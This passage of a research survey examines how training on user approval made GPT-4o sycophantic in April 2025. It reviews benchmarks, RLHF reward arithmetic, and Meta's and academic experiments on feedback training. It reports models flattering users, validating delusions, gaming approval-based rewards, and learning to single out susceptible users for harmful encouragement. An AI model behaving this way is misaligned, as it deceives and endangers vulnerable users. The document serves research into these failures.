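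The largest test covers a related problem, how models respond to users in a mental health crisis. Transluce (2026), a non-profit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between such users and 77 model variants. GPT-4o and two other models of its generation reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, compared with roughly 2% to 36% for the newest models.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) also studies how models respond to delusions. It focuses on the effects of long conversations, but it includes a condition with no earlier conversation, so it is one of the few tests of GPT-4o's first replies.

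| Test | Version of GPT-4o | What the score measures | GPT-4o | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 System Card | Latest in August 2025 | Sycophancy on fixed test messages | 0.145 | 0.052 (GPT-5 main chat model) |
| Kirgis and colleagues, app | In ChatGPT, October 2025 | Praise per turn over 20 turns | 1.66 | 0.78 (GPT-5 Instant) |
| Kirgis and colleagues, developer interface | chatgpt-4o-latest, October 2025 | Praise per turn over 20 turns | 1.98 | 0.77 (gpt-5-chat-latest) |
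| Nicholls and colleagues | Original release, May 2024 | Risky response to a first message, from 0 to 3 | 0.77 | 0.33 (GPT-5.2 Instant) |
| Transluce | Reached through the developer interface | Conversations that reinforced delusions or mania | 69–82%, with two other models | About 2–36% (newest models, several developers) |

The newer models do better on all these tests, which fits the view that developers can reduce such behaviour through training. None of the tests compares HH with GG, so they don't measure the size of the April change.

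The same product name can cover very different behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results for GPT-5, obtained through the developer interface, with another project's August results from the same 14 openings. In August, harmful behaviours outweighed protective ones by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. For the April update, there is no comparable pair of tests that used the same prompts and the same judge before and after the change.

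### Drift in GPT-4o

GPT-4o's behaviour also changes considerably during a conversation. To measure this, Nicholls and colleagues created a 116-turn conversation between GPT-5 Instant and a researcher playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They then gave five models twelve test messages from Lee, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it. The models treated GPT-5 Instant's earlier replies as their own.

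Human raters scored each answer from 0 to 3 on four kinds of risky behaviour, such as accepting a delusion as true or advising Lee to act on it. GPT-4o averaged 0.77 with no conversation history, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. It told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" when it had the full history. The weights and test messages were the same each time, so the earlier conversation must have caused the rise.

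The result does not carry over directly to April 2025. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which they distinguished from the "highly sycophantic variant" of 2025. Another model had written the earlier replies in the conversations, so the experiment measures how readily GPT-4o continues a pattern of bad replies, not how soon it would start one. The researchers collected only one answer to each message in each condition, and the raters knew how much conversation history preceded it.

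The risk score also leaves out praise, which the raters scored separately and which did not consistently rise and fall with the risky behaviours. GPT-4o averaged 1.00 for praise and 2.13 for validating delusions. The experiment therefore shows its drift most clearly in validation, which is one form of sycophancy, and is weaker evidence about the gushing compliments that made HH notorious.

Kirgis and colleagues let each model write its own replies throughout. In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions and raised the emotional stakes about equally in the first few turns, but differed sharply in the second half of the conversations. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help at first, but after about turn seven "started to escalate rapidly". A short test on these topics would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

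In the researchers' tests, GPT-4o did worse at the start of conversations through the developer interface than in the app, but after turn 15 it did about equally badly in both. The app adds a system prompt and safety filters, and OpenAI had announced that it might pass sensitive GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5. These additions seem to have improved the early turns more than the later ones. OpenAI's April patch may likewise have made first replies more sober and done little for long conversations, though nobody has published a test of that.

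Some models become safer as a troubling conversation goes on. In the experiment with Lee, the risk score of GPT-5.2 Instant fell from 0.33 with no history to 0.04 after 50 turns, as it began to treat his earlier messages as signs of illness. This may not hold for every later model or for much longer chats. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with up to 400 earlier messages, and Stanford's page on the benchmark reports that delusional behaviour became more common as the model received more of the conversation.

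### How a raised default and drift add up

As a rough approximation, a model's score after t turns is

S(t) = b + d(t),

where b is its score on a first reply and d(t) is the amount added by the conversation so far. For the original GPT-4o in the experiment with Lee, b was 0.77, and d was 0.73 after 50 turns and 1.35 after 116. The conversation therefore contributed more to the final score than the default did. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed the opposite pattern. It scored 1.65 with no history, and its score did not change significantly as the history grew.

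Suppose the April training had raised GPT-4o's b by 0.5, an invented figure, and left its drift unchanged. The three scores would have been 1.27, 2.00 and 2.62. A person deep in a long conversation would have encountered the 2.62 score and could not have known that the update accounted for only 0.5 of it. The full 0.5 increase would already have been present for someone asking a first question. Restoring the old weights would have removed that increase for everyone but left the drift in place.

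The sum is too simple in some ways. The scale stops at 3, and a flattering first reply may change what the user writes next, which makes d larger. Nicholls and colleagues suspect a similar effect in GPT-4o. Reports of delusions linked to the model were infrequent until about a year after its release, by which time updates had made it more sycophantic. The researchers suggest the weakness was there from the start and the updates may have made its effects worse, though they acknowledge that growing attention could also explain the rise in reports.

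Harm that developed over weeks of conversation with GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence about HH's default. The drift found in other versions does not count against OpenAI's diagnosis, because a model can be sycophantic by default and also drift over long conversations.

### Which versions researchers can still test

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and four other models from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, which cited TechCrunch. OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out the previous August, but kept it for paying subscribers after an outcry. By the end, only 0.1% of customers still used it, which Liberal.gr put at about 800,000 people.

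GPT-4o remained available in some form after it was removed from the app. In August 2026 Transluce wrote that older models such as GPT-4o were available only through the developer interface, and warned that they might have behaved differently in the app, which had its own safeguards. In December 2025 Nicholls and colleagues had been able to request the original May 2024 release.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives HH's identifier as gpt-4o-2025-04-25, but there is no sign that outsiders can still request HH or GG. They can't reach either one through the name chatgpt-4o-latest, because OpenAI provided it for testing whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time. If OpenAI has kept both checkpoints, it could still send each the same opening messages. Outside researchers would need OpenAI's help to compare the replies, and access to the weights to compare the activations, since the developer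 interface returns only text.

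## Why rewarding user approval can shift first replies

Outsiders can't compare first replies from HH and GG, but they can use reinforcement learning theory to work out how a new reward changes a model's replies. By this theory, a modest reward for approval can make flattery far more common, even if the total reward still favours candour. It is harder to say whether the extra flattery would appear in ordinary new chats or only with users who seem to want it.

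### What training maximises

Reinforcement learning starts from a reference model, usually the checkpoint that supervised fine-tuning produced. It raises the average reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, because a model that chases reward without limit tends to exploit errors in the scoring. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the objective as

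maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, r is the reward, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's reply probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. When engineers use several reward signals, r is their weighted sum. OpenAI has not published its objective, but its description of weighted signals fits this form.

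Lambert derives the model that solves this problem exactly:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To compare a flattering reply with a candid one, divide the first probability by the second, which cancels Z(x), and take logarithms:

log-odds after training = reference log-odds + (r_flattering − r_candid)/β.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of how many times more likely flattery is than candour. At 0 the two are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With a smaller β, the same difference in reward moves the model further.

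### How a small approval reward can undo a larger one

Suppose a user asks about the soggy cereal café, and the model can either praise the idea or list its problems. All the numbers are invented. The reference model's log-odds of flattering are 1, so it flatters 73.1% of the time. β is 0.5. The primary reward signal scores the candid reply 2 points higher, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 3 points higher.

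| Rewards in training | Reward for flattery minus reward for candour | Log-odds after training | Probability of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal alone, weight 1 | −2 | −3 | 4.7% |
| Primary signal alone, weight 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.8 | 14.2% |
| Primary signal at weight 1, thumbs signal at 0.3 | −1.1 | −1.2 | 23.1% |
| Primary signal at weight 0.7, thumbs signal at 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 | 50% |

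In the last row, candour still earns half a point more total reward than flattery, yet flattery is more than ten times as common as in the first row. Its log-odds have risen by 3 units, 1.8 from the thumbs signal and 1.2 from cutting the primary signal's weight. OpenAI said, with some hedging, that the April changes weakened its primary signal, which is the same kind of effect as cutting that signal's weight.

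The model in the last row also flatters less than the reference model it started from. Engineers who compared it only with that reference model would see an improvement. They would need to test it against the previous release to see the fault.

The same scale shows how several harmless-looking changes can combine. If flattery again starts at 4.7% and each of three changes adds 1 to the log-odds, one change raises it to 11.9%, which a team without a sycophancy test could easily miss. Two changes raise it to 26.9%, and all three raise it to 50%.

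The three separate increases add up to about 21 percentage points, less than half of the combined increase of 45. An ablation that reported percentages would therefore seem to show the changes reinforcing one another. In the formula, their effects add in log-odds, and the percentages rise faster only because a given step in log-odds changes a percentage most near 50%. To find out whether the April changes interacted, OpenAI would also need to compare them in log-odds.

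This arithmetic illustrates OpenAI's account but doesn't confirm it. Flattery would also have risen from 4.7% to 50% if one change had added 3 to the log-odds and the other two had added nothing.

### Why approval data favours agreement

The calculation assumed that users' clicks favour flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found a similar tendency in a public set of human preferences that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. The researchers compared pairs of replies on 23 features and used a statistical model to estimate how well each feature predicted people's preference. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also counted in a reply's favour, so when a user is wrong, a reward built from such data favours both agreeing with the user and being truthful.

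In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. If training optimises only weakly for reward, agreement becomes more common when agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. If it optimises strongly, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even when correcting replies score higher on average. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's probability of agreeing. A model that is almost certain to correct the user produces few agreeing replies for training to reinforce.

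Even if people prefer agreement most of the time, the learned reward may not favour it. The standard way of learning a reward from paired comparisons averages log-odds, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose, in another invented example, that agreement wins 60% of the votes in each of nine comparisons and 1% in a tenth. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, but its average log-odds are slightly below zero, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

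Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They used factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

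Their condition compares a trained model with its starting point, but the April question is about the difference between two trained models. In the worked example, the reward never favours flattery on average, yet flattery rises tenfold from one release to the next. Approval therefore had to offset only part of the primary signal for HH to flatter more than GG.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that rewards favour agreement more when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply, because people like to see their mistaken beliefs confirmed. ChatGPT users do both when they give a reply to their own message a thumbs up or thumbs down. But the researchers have not tested the conjecture, and their theory assumes that people compare two replies, while ChatGPT users rate one with each click. OpenAI has not explained how it turned these clicks into a reward.

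The preference for agreement also looks weaker in newer work than the simple explanation implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to rate how strongly replies in three preference datasets agreed with the user. For each dataset, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where people compare chatbots), and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

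When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to users' clicks in ChatGPT, because its voters are real users choosing what they like. Its result on these claims fits the conjecture about people who judge replies to their own prompts, but its overall gap was smaller than the one in Anthropic's data, where hired workers played the user.

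Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most of the users in a dataset are right, people will mostly reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may still learn that agreement in general earns reward.

Preference training can raise sycophancy even when the preferred replies don't agree with users more than the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This training raised how often the model abandoned correct answers under pressure, from 12% to 32%. Yet when only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

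Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the models that had written the replies. In the part of the data responsible for it, a large, fairly sycophantic model had written every preferred reply and a small, much less sycophantic model had written every rejected one. Training on this part alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the labels gave 0.6%. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the preferred replies, sycophancy rose by less than half as much. The fresher data in the April update could have added to the flattery in a similar way even if it contained no fawning examples, but this is speculative because OpenAI has not said that it trained on preferred and rejected replies in this way.

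### A general shift or a conditional policy

This does not guarantee that a neutral first reply would change. The formula applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes everything the model has received so far, including stored memories and earlier messages. If users reward flattery only when they are seeking reassurance, or only late in a chat, the best policy flatters in those situations and leaves other replies unchanged. The penalty discourages a broader change, because altering replies to neutral messages would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

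A general shift, by contrast, makes the model flatter users more often in its replies to ordinary opening messages. OpenAI's diagnosis of a faulty default is right only if this kind of shift occurred.

Models can learn to behave differently depending on the user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a simulation in which a model learned to single out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful replies. The preference data could teach a milder version of this, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people favoured agreeable replies more strongly in conversations where the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. A model could pick up on that apparent unwillingness in an opening message, which would change its first replies to such messages but not to neutral ones.

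Research on open models strengthens the objection. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. When a user named a wrong answer in the first message, post-trained models adopted it on 12–52% of the questions they could otherwise answer. When the user named it after the models had answered correctly, the models gave way on 61–100%.

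Post-training affected first answers and replies to pushback differently. Base models already leaned towards an answer that someone named in the prompt, and the post-trained models switched less often in their first answer because they held their own answers more firmly. But every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more readily than its base model when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Testing only first replies would have suggested that post-training reduced sycophancy. Yao and colleagues measured factual answers rather than praise, mostly in models far smaller than leading chatbots. Their results therefore show that training can mainly affect later turns, but not that it did so in HH.

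But real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, which makes a general shift more likely than the formula alone implies. The same weights produce replies to every prompt, so an adjustment that increases praise for one user may increase it for others. A reward model that has learned to score agreement highly regardless of context will also reward flattery in neutral chats.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a number, k, for how far a trait spreads beyond the kind of prompt used in training. It is the change in the trait under a neutral prompt divided by the change under the training kind of prompt. If k is 1, the trait carries over completely, and if it is 0, the model shows the change only in the training context. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on replies to requests for a particular trait, such as a playful answer, then measured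 eight traits with and without the request. Across 32 comparisons, k was close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes.

This favours a general shift, but the model learned by imitating examples rather than from rewards. The two kinds of prompt also differed by only a word or two. A long emotional conversation differs far more from a fresh chat, so flattery learned there might carry over less.

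The same researchers trained a small model, Gemma 2B, to praise and confirm users' solutions to one type of arithmetic problem. Every solution in the training data was correct, but the trained model also confirmed wrong solutions, including on other kinds of task. It did so less if the training prompts had included a statement such as "the above solution is correct", which already gave the model a reason to agree. A separate paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suggests that models trained this way may learn to show a trait only when a trigger is present.

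ChatGPT's old system prompt, which instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference, could have been such a trigger. If OpenAI had included it during training, the instruction would have accounted for some of the flattery, and the model might have learned to flatter mainly when the instruction was there. The 27 April patch would then have removed much of the problem. OpenAI has not disclosed which system prompts it used in training.

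It would also help to know which users clicked and at what point in their conversations, but OpenAI hasn't published that breakdown. If most clicks followed first replies, and users with many kinds of opening messages approved of flattery, the reward would have acted directly on the default. A conditional policy would be more likely if most clicks came late in long chats, or from a minority whom the model could recognise by their tone or stored memories.

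Even if users rewarded flattery only in some chats, giving the primary signal less weight could have changed replies in the others. Suppose that, in the invented example, clicks favour flattery by 5 points among users who ask for reassurance and not at all among everyone else. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, flattery rises to 77% for the first group. It also rises from 4.7% to 14.2% for everyone else, because the primary signal, which discouraged it, counts for less. If engineers had kept that signal at full weight, flattery for everyone else would have stayed at 4.7%.

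OpenAI believes that its primary signal lost influence. This would increase flattery wherever that signal had been limiting it, including in first replies to people who hadn't hinted that they wanted praise. OpenAI's belief therefore supports the diagnosis of a faulty default more directly than its remark about clicks does.

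## Experiments that trained chatbots on user feedback

Reinforcement learning theory does not settle whether rewarding a chatbot for approval would change its replies to ordinary opening messages. Meta has published two accounts of training chatbots on real users' reactions, and a group of academic and independent researchers has run a similar experiment with simulated users. Rewarding approval made a chatbot gushing and quick to say goodbye in Meta's work, and produced one that encouraged theft in the simulation. Only the simulation examined first replies separately, and its users were unusually keen to hear a particular answer.

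### Heart reactions in Meta AI

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest known parallel to OpenAI's click signal. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of them with a heart, to estimate how likely a user was to give a reply a heart. The model's input was the reply, the message before it and up to ten earlier turns.

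The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up clicks partly because hearts were more strongly associated with new users coming back. A 10-percentage-point increase in a user's heart ratio on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-ups. OpenAI had also looked at how often people returned when it chose HH.

The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training favoured the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. All three versions weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3. The weight on the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

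| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the larger increase was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one person can send many.

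Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. People tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even to a user who was typing gibberish.

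Han and colleagues report a 16% drop in helpfulness, but the percentage means little because preference scores have no natural zero. On the standard interpretation of these scores, a gap of 0.25 means a judge would prefer the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time.

The versions differed only in the weight of the heart reward, so that reward caused these changes. Helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, but giving the heart reward a weight of 0.3 reduced helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%. OpenAI believed its primary reward signal had lost influence in a similar way.

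The experiment is weaker evidence about sycophancy itself, because the researchers measured tone, and a cheerful goodbye does not mislead anyone. They did not test whether the model praised bad ideas or agreed with false claims. However, they found that the heart reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so it would have done little to discourage false praise.

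Of the three versions, the one with the repeated goodbyes did best on hearts. Han and colleagues preferred the middle version because they also looked at helpfulness and read the replies. OpenAI's A/B test of HH had the same weakness as judging by hearts alone, and the misgivings of the company's testers provided the kind of evidence that Han and colleagues got from reading replies.

Han and colleagues also tested whether ratings of single replies, such as clicks on ChatGPT, can replace the paired comparisons assumed in Shapira and colleagues' theory. They took pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on full pairs. Real clicks would probably work less well, because these labels came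 from careful comparisons.

### Thumbs-up clicks in Meta's social chatbots

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, developed from January 2024 to April 2025. The aim was to make conversations more engaging, so truthfulness mattered less than it does for ChatGPT.

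The main reward came from paid annotators who compared replies. The researchers also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as clicking thumbs-up, giving a heart or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning because a chatbot could too easily exploit their biases.

One such bias was against clarifying questions. Users often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked for more detail, then gave one to the final answer. The thumbs-up model therefore scored long answers higher than questions. This could affect first replies, because a good adviser might ask the café owner about rent and customers before giving an opinion.

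Nie and colleagues call another problem "ending bias". Users typically clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The researchers describe these phrases as flattery and write that the bias reproduced the sycophancy problem in ChatGPT. That comparison is their interpretation, and closing pleasantries are very different from GPT-4o's praise for a plan to sell excrement on a stick.

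They also cite the failure of their twelfth version, V12, as a reason for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning. On one of their reward measures, V12 scored higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users but on only 43.7% of internal test conversations. In the live test, the number of people engaging hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored highly but people did not find more engaging.

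V12 is poor evidence about the effect of training on thumbs-up clicks. Nie and colleagues never explicitly say they trained it on those clicks, and the 70.7% figure comes from a model of preferences between replies. V12 also failed differently from HH, which users liked in OpenAI's A/B test. Han and colleagues' models are a better parallel to HH because real users did give them more hearts.

After V12, the researchers capped these win rates at 65% and reported that later versions stayed within the limit. But their results show 68.1% for V14, one of the most successful versions. In V12, the gap between the two kinds of conversation was probably a better warning sign than the high score alone.

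After these problems, Nie and colleagues used the thumbs-up and continuation models only to help select fine-tuning examples. The chatbot could still learn from users' approval, but it could not keep adjusting its replies during reinforcement learning to raise the predicted number of clicks. OpenAI used its click signal as a reward, which Nie and colleagues advise against.

A chatbot's replies can also become more positive with little feedback from users. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in the first version to 55.6% in the seventh. This rise came before the public launch, while the researchers were relying mainly on annotators. Positive sentiment isn't sycophancy, but the trend fits reports that GPT-4o already flattered people before OpenAI added a training signal based on users' clicks.

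### What the timing of clicks implies

A uniform shift would raise the log-odds of flattery by the same amount at every point in a conversation. The formula for mixed rewards gives this result only if flattery raises the reward equally at every point, and the ending bias suggests that it doesn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thumbs signal favours a flattering reply by 1 point at the start of a chat and by 4 points at the end. The signal's weight is 0.3, β is 0.5, and the model initially flatters in 4.7% of both opening and closing replies. Training then raises flattery to 8.3% in opening replies and 35% in closing ones. A developer who averaged over whole conversations would see a large increase and might wrongly assume that first replies had changed just as much.

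The tendency to click more at the end of a conversation matters because closing replies have distinctive wording, and a reward model can learn to score that wording highly. If people simply clicked more when saying goodbye, whatever the reply said, flattering and candid replies would gain equally and training would favour neither.

A reward model that has linked warm farewells to clicks, without learning that they belong at the end of a chat, will reward them in the middle and perhaps in the first reply. This happened to some extent in Han and colleagues' experiment, even though their reward model had access to the earlier turns. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation and received a farewell.

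The overall figures do not show how far the habit spread. "Bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies, so its odds roughly quadrupled. They may have quadrupled throughout the conversation, or risen much more near the end and hardly at all at the start. Counts for each turn would settle this, but Han and colleagues did not publish them. The ending bias is evidence against an equal shift at every turn, but it is compatible with a raised default and a larger increase later on.

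An experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests another reason to expect larger changes in later replies. They removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so the chatbot could not earn reward for emojis directly. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was copying emojis from earlier turns in its training prompts, and that training had strengthened this tendency. Emojis may also have increased because they go with excited wording that the reward model still favoured. If flattery works the same way, a model that praises the café in its first reply will be more likely to praise it again, even if the user's messages remain neutral.

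The position of training examples in a conversation also does not reliably show where their effect will appear. Blank and colleagues' preference data made their model more likely to give in when users objected. Yet only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 of them. Clicks on first replies could therefore change later behaviour, just as clicks on farewells could change opening replies.

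### Simulated users who reward bad advice

The simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence about first replies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Another language model played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

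In two of the four settings, each conversation consisted of one message and one reply, so any change appeared in the model's first reply. In one of these, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drinking, theft or violence, and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The model almost never did this before training, but it learned to do so within a few rounds. In the other, users asked political questions that hinted at their views. The model often agreed with them before training, and afterwards it endorsed even the most extreme views.

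This shows that rewarding approval can change a chatbot's first reply in a conversation. It doesn't show that replies to neutral messages would change, because the test messages made clear what the user wanted to hear. The therapy prompts also included notes on the person's history and character, much like ChatGPT's stored memories.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible to harmful encouragement, so that only they would reward it. The model singled out these users, 2% of the total, based on the notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

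To find out what other clues would do, the researchers ran further versions in which half the users were susceptible.

| Difference between susceptible and other users | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in the opening message, no notes | To target susceptible users, faster than with notes about gullibility |
| Faint hints in the opening message, no notes | To tell them apart over two turns, but hardly from one |
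| Liking red or blue, according to the notes | To target users who liked red |
| None in the opening message | To find out during the conversation, with many mistakes |

Two separate effects in the last version matter for the April case. The model gave harmful encouragement in 75% of conversations with susceptible users, so it had learned to adapt to what people revealed as they talked. It also gave harmful encouragement in 20% of conversations with users who had not rewarded such replies. When a model can't tell which users want encouragement, it applies some of what it learns from one group to the other.

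HH was probably not targeting users this precisely. A well-targeted model would not flatter people who dislike it, yet many of those who complained in April 2025 plainly did. But even a well-targeted model could have flattered some of them by mistake, because a mocking pitch for a soggy cereal café reads much like a sincere one.

The trained models also did surprisingly well on standard sycophancy tests. Williams and colleagues gave them two, one with quiz questions and one asking for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. Scores often did not change from the original model's, even when every user in training had been susceptible. When 2% of users had been susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

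A sycophancy test before launch might therefore have missed the April model's fault if the test messages differed from those where users rewarded flattery. Rewarding a model for user approval also does not necessarily make it more flattering everywhere, since these models changed drastically in the trained settings and hardly at all on the tests. However, the harmful behaviour spread to related kinds of problem, and often between the four settings, so it was not tied to particular prompts.

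The main training in these experiments had no separate reward for honesty or safety alongside the reward for user approval, whereas OpenAI had several other signals. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved scores on the standard tests. A model with strong safety training can therefore score better on these tests without being much safer for susceptible users.

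The same researchers found similar problems in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. No other group is known to have directly replicated the work. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studied a related danger and found that a small amount of malicious feedback from a few ordinary users could make a model give false information to users in general.

### How the designs compare with OpenAI's case

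| Work | Source of approval | What varied | What stayed fixed | Separate results for first replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Hearts from real users | Weight of the heart reward | Starting model, helpfulness and safety weights | No |
| Nie and colleagues | Annotators' choices, plus real users' reactions | Data, rewards and methods, across 15 versions | No single recipe | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Ratings from simulated users | Setting, share of susceptible users, clues about them | Basic training method | Yes, in two of four settings |
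| OpenAI's April update | Clicks from real users, plus other signals | Click signal, memory, fresher data and unnamed changes | Not disclosed | None published |

Han and colleagues' experiment supports OpenAI's account best because it shows that adding a modest reward for real users' approval is enough to change a large chatbot's manner. But it varied only one of the things OpenAI changed in April. It cannot show whether memory or fresher data strengthened the effect, or whether OpenAI gave its click signal a comparable weight.

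Hearts and thumbs-ups may also reward different things. Nie and colleagues interpreted a heart as a sign that a reply had touched someone, and a thumbs-up as a sign that it was helpful or accurate, so training on hearts may produce more gushing than training on thumbs-ups. In Han and colleagues' test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This doesn't prove that the model changed most in those chats, because people there may have responded more to the same change in tone.

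The live tests also do not separate the model's default from drift, because a warmer model may draw warmer messages from users. Han and colleagues partly avoided this problem by scoring every version on the same fixed prompts, so changes in users' behaviour cannot explain differences between the scores. The predicted chance of a heart was 33% higher for the version with the largest heart weight than for the one without a heart reward. But the researchers did not report opening messages separately, so the increase may have come mostly from prompts with several earlier turns.

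When Meta trained its social chatbots, Nie and colleagues made sure that at least 10% of the conversations they selected were first turns, because they considered first impressions critical. This shows that developers can control how much of the training acts directly on the default. OpenAI has not published the share of first turns for the April update.

### Activations before and after training

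No known published study has trained a chatbot on real users' approval and compared its activations before and after, though some research comes close.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* identified a direction for sycophancy in the activations of three open model families and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In each family, the four highest-scoring datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning. Behavioural tests also indicated that preference training was not the main source, since it raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These results weaken any general claim that preference training is what makes models sycophantic. They are less informative about HH, because the researchers studied already released checkpoints and did not add a reward for users' clicks.

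Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, examined the activations of models that had already learned from human feedback. They trained probes, small models that predict a quantity from activations, to estimate the feedback a reply would have received. They then compared the estimates with the true feedback to check how accurately a model had learned what people rewarded. A comparison of HH and GG would instead aim to measure how far the model's starting point had moved between two checkpoints.

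## Experiments that read personality traits from a model's activations

To measure how far training has shifted a model's default behavior, researchers need a direction in its activations that tracks a trait such as sycophancy. Experiments on open models have found such directions for several kinds of sycophancy, and a direction found in one checkpoint often still works in the next. However, most of these experiments test whether a direction can sort prompts or replies within a single model, which is easier than showing that the model's default has shifted.

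### How researchers make a trait direction

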